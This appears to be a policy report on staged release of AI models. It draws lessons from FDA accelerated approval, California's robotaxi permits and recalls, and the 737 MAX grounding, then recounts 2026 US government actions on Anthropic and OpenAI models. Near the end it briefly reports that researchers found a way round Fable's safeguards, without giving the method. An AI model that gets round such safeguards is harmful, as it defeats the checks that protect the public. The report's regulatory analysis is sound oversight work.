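Before a company tests a drug in people, it must send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. Three phases of trials come before approval and a fourth comes after it. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, gives these typical figures.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
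| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Get first evidence that the drug works, and more on side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether a specific group of patients benefits, and collect most of the safety data | 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Monitor safety in wider use | |

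On these figures, only 6 or 7% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Many drugs fail because they don't work, but a staged release of an AI model mainly tests for harm, so models would probably fail much less often. Still, if every model passed every release condition for years, outsiders could reasonably doubt that the conditions tested anything.

The company can begin phase 1 without formal approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), it may start 30 days after the FDA receives its application, or sooner if the agency agrees, unless the FDA orders a clinical hold. Grounds for a hold include an unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators, misleading material for volunteers, and too little information about the risks. The FDA rarely orders holds and usually just sends comments. These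 are only advice unless a hold order comes with them.

Some commenters on the draft rules wanted the FDA to delay a hold until the company had spoken to the responsible official, or even exhausted its appeals. The FDA defended its procedures in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* by noting that reviewers have little time, because trials can start after 30 days and change direction once under way.

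What happens if the FDA does nothing depends on how many people would be exposed. A trial in a few dozen closely watched volunteers can go ahead, but the company can't sell the drug to the public until the FDA approves it, normally on the evidence of two large controlled trials. A staging law could copy this by letting stage 1 of the hypothetical model open if the regulator doesn't respond, while requiring the regulator to make a decision before general access.

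### Selling a drug before the proof is complete

Accelerated approval is the closest parallel to releasing a model early with a duty to correct it later. The FDA created it in 1992, when people with HIV were dying while they waited for full trials. It allows a company to sell a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer drug might be approved because it shrinks tumours, before trials show whether patients live longer or feel better. The company must then complete a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

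The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 accelerated approvals up to June 2025. They include those for early HIV drugs and for imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia.

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) used public FDA data to examine how often cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023 were later shown to benefit patients. They counted each approved use separately, because a drug can be approved for several cancers, and found 129. Companies had had more than five years to complete their trials for the 46 uses approved by 2017. Of those 46, 20 (43%) had been shown to lengthen survival or improve quality of life, 19 had not, and seven had no results yet. But the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to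 regular approval, so at least nine received it without being shown to provide either benefit.

Across the full sample, the FDA had converted 48 uses. It based 19 conversions on longer survival and 28 on another surrogate, most often progression-free survival, the time patients live without their cancer getting worse. It made the remaining conversion despite a negative trial.

The 43% probably understates how many of the drugs are useful. Patients whose cancer gets worse often switch to other treatments, which can hide a difference in survival, and a drug that delays the disease may be worth taking even if it doesn't extend life. But the FDA has less power to find out whether a drug is useful once it has converted the accelerated approval to a regular one. Cliff says in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that it is then harder to get further trials finished on time and to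 withdraw the drug.

Early access also did a lot of good, but very unevenly. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, received cancer drugs during the period of early access. About 45% got a drug for a use that prolonged survival, and 17% got one for a use that later lost its approval. By the study's model, early access added about 76,000 years of life, but three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of those years.

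Outside cancer, the record looks somewhat better. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 uses approved between 1992 and 2018. The FDA converted three-quarters of them to regular approval. One in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, and one use kept its approval for more than 11 years before the FDA withdrew it for lack of evidence.

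Many confirmatory trials also ran late. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a federal inspector's finding from 2022 that 35 of 104 unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. One reason is that once doctors can prescribe a new drug, fewer patients join a trial in which they might not get it. The company also has less reason to hurry, because it is already selling the drug and a trial could end those sales. An AI developer that still owed a study after general access would be in the same position.

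### Twelve years of Makena

On 3 February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injected synthetic hormone, to prevent premature birth in women who were pregnant with one baby and had given birth prematurely before. According to Fortune (2023), the FDA relied on a small study. The agency required a confirmatory study, which did not verify any benefit. In 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval, and the company, Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing.

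The hearing took place in October 2022. Outside advisers voted, the presiding officer wrote a report, and both sides had until 6 March 2023 to respond to it. On 6 April, the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew Makena and its generic versions. Fortune reports that the FDA had never before forced a drug with this kind of approval off the market, because other companies had given way once they knew an order was coming. (The FDA had overruled the maker of the cancer drug Avastin in 2011, but only on its use for breast cancer.)

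The contested withdrawal of Makena took 30 months, during which doctors could still prescribe a drug that had no confirmed benefit and could cause blood clots and depression. But Makena had already been on the market for more than nine years when the FDA proposed withdrawal, so an instant hearing would have shortened its time there by only about a fifth. The length of the earlier years depended on how long it took to finish the trial and act on its result.

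Some stock was still in circulation after the decision, and the FDA told patients with questions to talk to their healthcare provider. The developer of a hosted model can cut off every user within minutes, so any comparable delay would come entirely from gathering evidence and making the decision.

### What the 2022 reform changed

In late 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. The FDA can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, as FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) explains. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. Before the reform, FDA rules already said that trials should be under way, but the agency "couldn't say no" to a drug that met the other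 criteria, according to FDA official Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, quoted by RAPS.

The reform's first effect came quickly. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that 10 of the 11 new products that received accelerated approval in 2023 already had confirmatory trials running or finished. This should shorten the wait for full approval. FDA figures in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* show that cancer drugs took an average of three years to move to full approval when the trial was already running, and 4.9 years when it started later. Some of this gap may exist because companies with better drugs or more money start their trials earlier. It is also too soon to know how many of the trials that the reform prompted will finish on time.

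Faster withdrawals are harder to credit to the law. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since, but the FDA had begun withdrawing unproven approvals before Congress acted. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6 years for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017.

The new withdrawal procedure has been tested in one contested case, over Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The FDA approved it in February 2021 after a study of 97 patients with no comparison group. In May the company submitted results from a confirmatory trial of 495 patients. Median survival was about five months shorter on Pepaxto than on the other drug. That difference could have been due to chance, but the trial had also missed its main goal of delaying the disease's progression. The company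 then reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group, contrary to the analysis plan it had agreed with the FDA, and concluded that the trial had succeeded.

The FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) recounts that the agency put the drug's trials on partial hold within two months of the results but took much longer to remove the approval. The company offered to withdraw the drug in October 2021, then changed its mind in January 2022. Outside advisers voted 14 to 2 against the drug in September 2022. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and issued its final decision in February 2024.

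That took about seven months from proposal to decision, compared with 30 for Makena and 11 for Avastin under the old procedure. The decision came 33 months after the trial results. A staging law therefore needs a deadline for the regulator to act on bad results, as well as one for deciding appeals. The appeal procedure is worth copying. The official who decides must have had no part in the proposal and must not work under anyone who did. This is stricter than the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary who issued an order could also hear the challenge to it.

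### Safety problems that appear after approval

A confirmatory trial tests whether a drug works, but unexpected harms can appear even in drugs with regular approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety announcements. They found that 71 drugs (32%) had at least one of these events, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so most of the drugs remained useful once doctors knew more about the risk.

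Trials can miss a drug's harms partly because they are small and short. According to MDedge, most of the trials that support approval have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, even if none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 300 cases among the first 300,000 people to take the drug.

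Drugs with accelerated approval had safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs, after adjustment for other characteristics. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times the rate. Officials may make worse decisions when time is running out, or difficult drugs may take longer to review. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, which fits the second explanation. Either way, a regulator that approves an AI model on the last permitted day should watch it more closely afterwards.

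Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. This share is not comparable with Downing's 32% because it includes ordinary new warnings. The study also had no comparison group of cancer drugs with regular approval. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for those analyses because it already suspected safety problems, but the companies may also have found more problems because they were required to look for them.

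The hypothetical model would reach general access about 172 days after its first outside user, far less time than the typical drug in either study took to have its first safety event.

### Restricted distribution

US law lets the FDA require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for drugs that are too useful to ban but too dangerous for ordinary prescription. The strictest programmes restrict who can prescribe, dispense and receive a drug, much as trusted access restricts who can use an AI system.

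Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, and it is now also a cancer treatment. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients must enrol in a safety programme. Women who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and each prescription covers at most four weeks. Sodium oxybate, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, is closer to the AI case because criminals have used the same substance to drug victims. Patients can get it only through a certified central pharmacy, which can check for duplicate prescriptions and suspicious requests.

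These medicines programmes check more than identity. A woman who could become pregnant needs a new pregnancy test before her next supply of thalidomide, even if she passed every check last month. OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Mythos programmes mainly screen users, but a verified security firm can still attack a network it has no right to test. For the most dangerous functions, a law could require time-limited proof of permission for each target.

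Restrictions also need a way to end. The FDA dropped the safety programme for the schizophrenia drug clozapine in 2025, after deciding that the drug's benefits would outweigh its risk of a dangerous fall in white blood cells without it. Companies have also misused restricted distribution, citing it to refuse to sell samples to makers of generic versions, until Congress gave those makers a right to sue in 2019. An AI developer could likewise cite safety to refuse access to competitors or researchers who criticise it, so someone independent should hear complaints.

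### How far the comparison with AI holds

A drug's molecule stays the same, so a trial that ends years after approval is still evidence about the product on sale. AI models are replaced much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and a three-year study of either would probably end after most users had moved on. A duty to confirm safety therefore has to produce results within weeks or months and carry over to new versions in the same family. AI developers also have an advantage over drug companies, because they can often repair the model itself. A drug company can change the dose, the label or the choice of patients, but not the molecule.

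Medicines and AI also differ in who bears the risk. Accelerated approval is for seriously ill patients with few other options, who may reasonably accept an uncertain drug after talking to a doctor, and most of the possible harm falls on them. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-assisted fraud never agreed to the risk and does not benefit from early access. Urgent need was a good reason to give defenders of critical software early access to Mythos Preview, but a regulator also has to consider the risk to everyone outside the programme.

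Randomised trials would also work well for AI models. Doctors could hardly have noticed Pepaxto's effect on survival from their own patients, because it appeared only when patients on the drug were compared with a similar group on another drug. In stage 2, the developer could give the new model to 1,000 of the 2,000 organisations, chosen at random, and leave the rest on its predecessor, with 10 million sessions in each group. Suppose the old model causes one moderately serious incident per million sessions, and the developer detects them all. If there were 30 incidents with the new model and ten with the old, the new one would almost certainly be worse. If there were 20 and ten, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Splitting the organisations would halve the new model's sessions, which would weaken the evidence on rare faults.

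Attackers undermine this design because they can choose which half to join. A patient can't easily move to the other half of a trial, but a criminal can look for an account in whichever half has the more useful model, and the victims may belong to neither half. Attackers can also adapt faster than diseases. Bacteria take time to evolve resistance to antibiotics, while an attacker can read about a successful method and copy it the same day. A clean record against attackers therefore goes out of date much faster than the results of a drug trial, and paid testers have to keep renewing it.

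The argument for gathering evidence early still applies despite all these differences, because it depends on incentives that drug companies and AI developers share. Before stage 1 of the hypothetical model's release begins, the developer should hire outside testers, switch on monitoring and agree with the regulator on what counts as an incident. During stage 2, it should start the tests needed for general access, while it still has something to gain by finishing them.

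AI regulators will also have to rely on surrogates. The share of dangerous requests a model refuses is a surrogate for the harm it avoids, just as a smaller tumour is a surrogate for a longer life. Refusal rates could be enough to open stage 2, but the regulator should require data on incidents before general access, or it will repeat the FDA's practice of accepting one surrogate as confirmation of another. The developer should file its method of analysis beforehand, so that it can't reclassify awkward cases as Pepaxto's maker did.

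The FDA's main difficulty is that an accelerated approval continues until the agency withdraws it. The European Union's nearest equivalent, conditional marketing authorisation, lasts one year unless it is renewed. A staging law could likewise make each permission expire. A developer that missed its deadline for evidence would then lose the right to add users, and the regulator would not have to win a case first.

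Expiry is much harder to enforce once people depend on the product. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease in children, failed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, but the FDA gave it regular approval for children who could still walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that the company stop all shipments. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, families campaigned to restore access, and the agency relented for patients who could still walk. Some of those families had no comparable treatment. In stage 2, most organisations using an AI model still have their old system, so a regulator could let a permission lapse with far less resistance than after general access.

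## What self-driving cars and aircraft show about permits, groundings and recalls

The FDA took 30 months to remove Makena after proposing it, but transport regulators can act within days. In November 2026, California barred Alphabet's Waymo from running driverless taxis on freeways, five days after the last incident behind the order, but let them keep running on city streets. California also requires companies to release driverless cars to the public in stages, and its rules are probably the closest working example of a staged-release law for an AI system.

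### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and how an automated car may drive. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver who can take over, then tests them without one, and then applies for a deployment permit, which allows commercial use. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately decides whether the company may carry passengers. CPUC (2022) describes four passenger programmes, which depend on the DMV's permits.

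| DMV permit | Testing the company must finish first | Passenger service that the CPUC can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None on public roads | Free rides with a safety driver |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | Free driverless rides |
| Deployment | 50,000 miles at each earlier phase for driverless service | Paid rides, with or without a safety driver |

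The mileages come from rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026, summarised in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy trucks, which the state had excluded, need 500,000 miles at each phase. For ordinary cars, the mileage proves little by itself. By the RAND method described earlier, a car would need 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matched human drivers, about 80 times the required mileage. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case that each company must now submit. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the DMV will judge the substance of these safety cases, but that the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" that would justify refusing a deployment permit.

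A deployment permit covers only stated conditions. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the deployment rules, lists seven changes that need fresh approval. They include driving on a new type of road, in a new area or at different hours, and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. For an ordinary car, the company must file an updated safety case and complete another 25,000 test miles. The list omits increases in the number of cars and new versions of the driving software, although the DMV can immediately suspend a company that adds undisclosed functions. A staging law for AI would need to cover the equivalents, the number of sessions and the version of the model, because those are the two things it most needs to control.

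The first permits for paid rides were narrow. In February 2022, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, could charge for rides with a safety driver, but only on selected San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and at up to 30 miles an hour. Waymo could operate in parts of two counties at any hour and at up to 65 miles an hour. Neither could operate in heavy fog or rain.

A company that needs approval from two agencies may also have to wait twice. According to Waymo's application to the CPUC, the DMV approved a much larger service area, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. The CPUC approved the matching passenger safety plan almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). Waymo did not apply to the CPUC until late January and added material in May, so the agencies did not cause all of the delay.

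### How Cruise lost its permits

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first and to expand the service incrementally (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC*, 2023).

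A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. This exposed fewer people to any fault while the DMV investigated, but it did not fix the cars.

On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her severely.

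Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the full video but that poor internet connections had probably interrupted it in some meetings. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it, which left regulators to notice it for themselves.

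The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, with no set end date. It said the cars were not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented safety information, according to Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023). Hull and Welch (2023), in *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*, reported that Cruise could still test with a safety driver. By allowing only this testing, the DMV had in effect returned the company to the first stage.

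In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a crash. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of such a crash was between 5% and 39% over the roughly 5 million miles Cruise's driverless cars had covered by then, and at most 0.5% over 50,000 test miles. A longer testing stage would probably not have found this fault, so protecting the public depended on responding quickly and honestly to the first case.

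The penalties for the incomplete account were small. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the CPUC and $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which had received crash reports that left out the dragging. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was not the only cause. But the suspension kept Cruise from earning money in its main market for over a year, which cost it far more than the $2.1 million in penalties.

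### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo received the same permission as Cruise on the same day in August 2023. The city challenged Waymo's permit in court, but a 2025 appeal ruling upheld it, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Waymo did not open its San Francisco service to everyone until June 2024. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and that a year later it was providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets alone.

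Waymo has also published much more evidence of its safety. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records. Because many minor crashes go unreported, they adjusted the human injury figures upwards, and they also allowed for differences in where Waymo drives. They reported in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious-injury crashes ran from 39% to 99%, because there were few such crashes. Waymo has since reported that the reduction was about 90% over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

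Critics object that Waymo's employees did the analysis, that the correction for unreported crashes is an estimate, and that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo avoids the problem with police records by counting insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers would have had. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated cars, says nobody can yet tell whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Even at the average American driver's rate, Waymo's 127 million miles would bring only one or two deaths.

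There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less on city streets, but little evidence from freeways, where different problems appeared. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes a federal recall notice on six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem, but more incidents followed in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. It then suspended freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents in total and says the recall was the fleet's sixth.

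Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo says the Burlingame incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city, although the order covered only California.

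A good record on one kind of road was weak evidence of how a self-driving car would perform on another. California requires 25,000 more test miles for a new road type, but that testing is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only when a robotaxi approaches a closed ramp with unusual signs.

### Recalling a car without moving it

An American car company that identifies a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, describing the defect, the vehicles affected, the events that led to the finding and the planned remedy. It must then tell owners and repair the cars for free. This legally counts as a recall even if the remedy is only a software update sent over the internet. Waymo operates its whole fleet, so it can update every car itself, much as an AI developer can replace a model it hosts.

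A company may have to file a recall before it has a remedy. After the freeway ban, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. They covered 4,488 vehicles, the entire driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Keeping the cars off freeways contained the problem in the meantime.

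Installing an update on every car does not prove that it works. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its cars had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and said it had finished installing the new software on 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the agency began examining whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the installation was finished. A company could report 100% of cars repaired whether or not the repair worked. A regulator therefore has to check whether the fault still occurs, and do so much sooner than a year after the repair.

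NHTSA gets much of its information from crash reports. Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Under the June 2025 version, they must report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, within five days and many lesser ones monthly. The agency's defect investigators look for patterns, demand more data from the company and can seek a recall. California's rules require companies to send the state the same reports, and would keep the June 2025 requirements in force even if NHTSA cancelled its order. A similar clause would be a useful precaution in any state law that relies on federal reporting.

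The standing order covers crashes, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not trigger a report. The school district in Austin found many of the violations in video from its own buses. California's 2026 rules partly fill this gap by requiring data on stalled cars and hard braking. They also let police issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent.

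An open recall also gives the DMV grounds to suspend the affected cars immediately. In November 2026, it could therefore have tried to stop Waymo's whole fleet, but it kept to the freeway ban. That was proportionate, because the cars had a good record on city streets. But a company that expects a suspension may hesitate to admit a defect, which is another reason to restrict only the faulty function where possible.

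### The 737 MAX

Aviation regulators order corrections through airworthiness directives, which require operators to inspect, modify or stop flying a type of aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration issued a directive quickly after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, but it was too weak.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees because it has too few specialists to check everything. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful as first planned, but some of the FAA officials responsible for assessing it did not know this. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to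 leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel that reviewed the certification in 2019 found that the FAA had not been fully aware of how MCAS worked.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused the MCAS software to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave airlines three days to add flight-manual instructions for recognising the problem and switching off the motor that moved the tail. The directive did not require changes to the software or mention MCAS by name.

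In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The agency considered the new instructions sufficient while Boeing rewrote the software, so it let the aircraft keep flying. The estimate became public only a year later, at a hearing of the House transportation committee.

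On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the motor, as the instructions required, but could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They later switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The FAA mistakenly treated a temporary measure as if it controlled the risk. The directive relied on pilots to diagnose, within seconds and amid several alarms, a fault in a system that many had only just heard of. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it responds to a fault by warning customers to check the model's actions. If 1% of the 2,000 organisations using the hypothetical model miss the warning, 20 remain exposed. A warning may be adequate for a day or two, or for minor harm, but a law should require the developer to switch off the function when its failure would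 cause severe harm.

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union did so a day later. Even then, the FAA said it had no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one on 13 March. The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. The FAA's directive of November 2020 required new software that compared both sensors, acted only once each time the nose rose too high and could not overpower the pilots. Airlines also had to move some wiring, test the sensors and make a check flight with each stored aircraft before it carried passengers again. Pilots needed new training, including simulator time. For newly built aircraft, the FAA took back the final inspections it had delegated to Boeing.

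In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a fine of $244 million and $500 million for the victims' families. Delegation had left the FAA dependent on what Boeing chose to tell it, so a few people could defeat the whole review by concealing information. An AI law that relied on outside auditors would have the same weakness unless it required developers to report any later change that made an assessed function more powerful.

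### What a staging law can borrow

Reversible permits are the most useful idea to take from California. The DMV could ban freeway driving in days because Waymo's permit already treated road types separately. An AI permit could list web access, fine-tuning and unsupervised actions separately too, so a regulator could suspend one without withdrawing the model from 2,000 organisations.

California's appeals procedure is quick but not very independent. A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold the hearing within another 21 days. The restriction stays in place meanwhile, which is sensible when people could be hurt. The department's director or one of its employees conducts the hearing. The FDA's procedure is better because the official who proposes a withdrawal is not the one who decides on it. California's deployment permits also have no expiry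 date.

The Cruise and Boeing cases show why the law should impose a duty of candour, which requires companies to volunteer important facts without being asked. After an AI incident, the developer should begin its first report with the worst outcome it knows of and provide the complete record of the model's actions, including what happened after the model first appeared to stop. It should have to correct any omission within 24 hours of discovering it. A developer should not be penalised for honest gaps in an early report, but if it omits a fact that 100 employees already know, it should lose its protection from fines and, in serious cases, its permission to stay in the current stage.

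The comparison is weaker for limiting exposure. A robotaxi can operate only where its company allows, and it can hurt only people nearby. A user of a hosted AI model may be in one country and the victims in several others, so restricting a model to San Francisco would protect almost nobody. The harmful text or code also remains after the developer closes the account. The closest equivalents to a car's service area are the model's tools, its users and the systems it can reach, which are harder to define and easier to disguise.

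Traffic accidents are also much easier to see than harm from AI models. Construction workers notice a car among their cones, police can stop it, and another driver filmed the Waymo that tried to pass the officers in San Francisco. Harm from an AI model often has no such witnesses, so a regulator that waited for complaints, as road regulators can to some extent, would miss much of it.

Regulators can also compare self-driving cars with human drivers, because governments have counted crashes and miles driven for decades. They could make a similar comparison for an AI model that does routine work, such as processing insurance claims, if someone first measured how often people make the same mistakes. No comparable human figure exists for an AI agent that can attack thousands of computer systems at once, because no single person has ever had the chance to do that.

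## How the US government staged AI releases in 2026

In June and July 2026, the US government controlled the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI without rules like California's for driverless cars, which set out in advance which permits a company needs and who can suspend them. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, then let them return in steps. It also had OpenAI give GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers before anyone else. All this happened within weeks of an executive order that described the government's review of new models as voluntary.

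### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to produce a voluntary framework and a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

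President Trump signed the AI executive order less than two weeks after shelving an earlier version. That version would have required companies to give the government access 90 days before release, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It sets no penalty for developers that do not take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Skadden, warned that such developers might still find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

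The order covers only the beginning of a staged release. Its 30 days come before the first trusted partners get the model, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The order does not specify how long those partners should have the model to themselves, what anyone should learn from their use, or what must happen before the public gets it. It also covers only hacking ability, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous only in biology.

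### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on Tuesday 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same model, but Fable, which was for the public, had stronger safeguards than Mythos, which was for a small group of partners. Anthropic had spent the previous weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

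Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, told officials on Thursday night that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

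The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for exports that the general rules may not restrict. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied "until further notice" and carried criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

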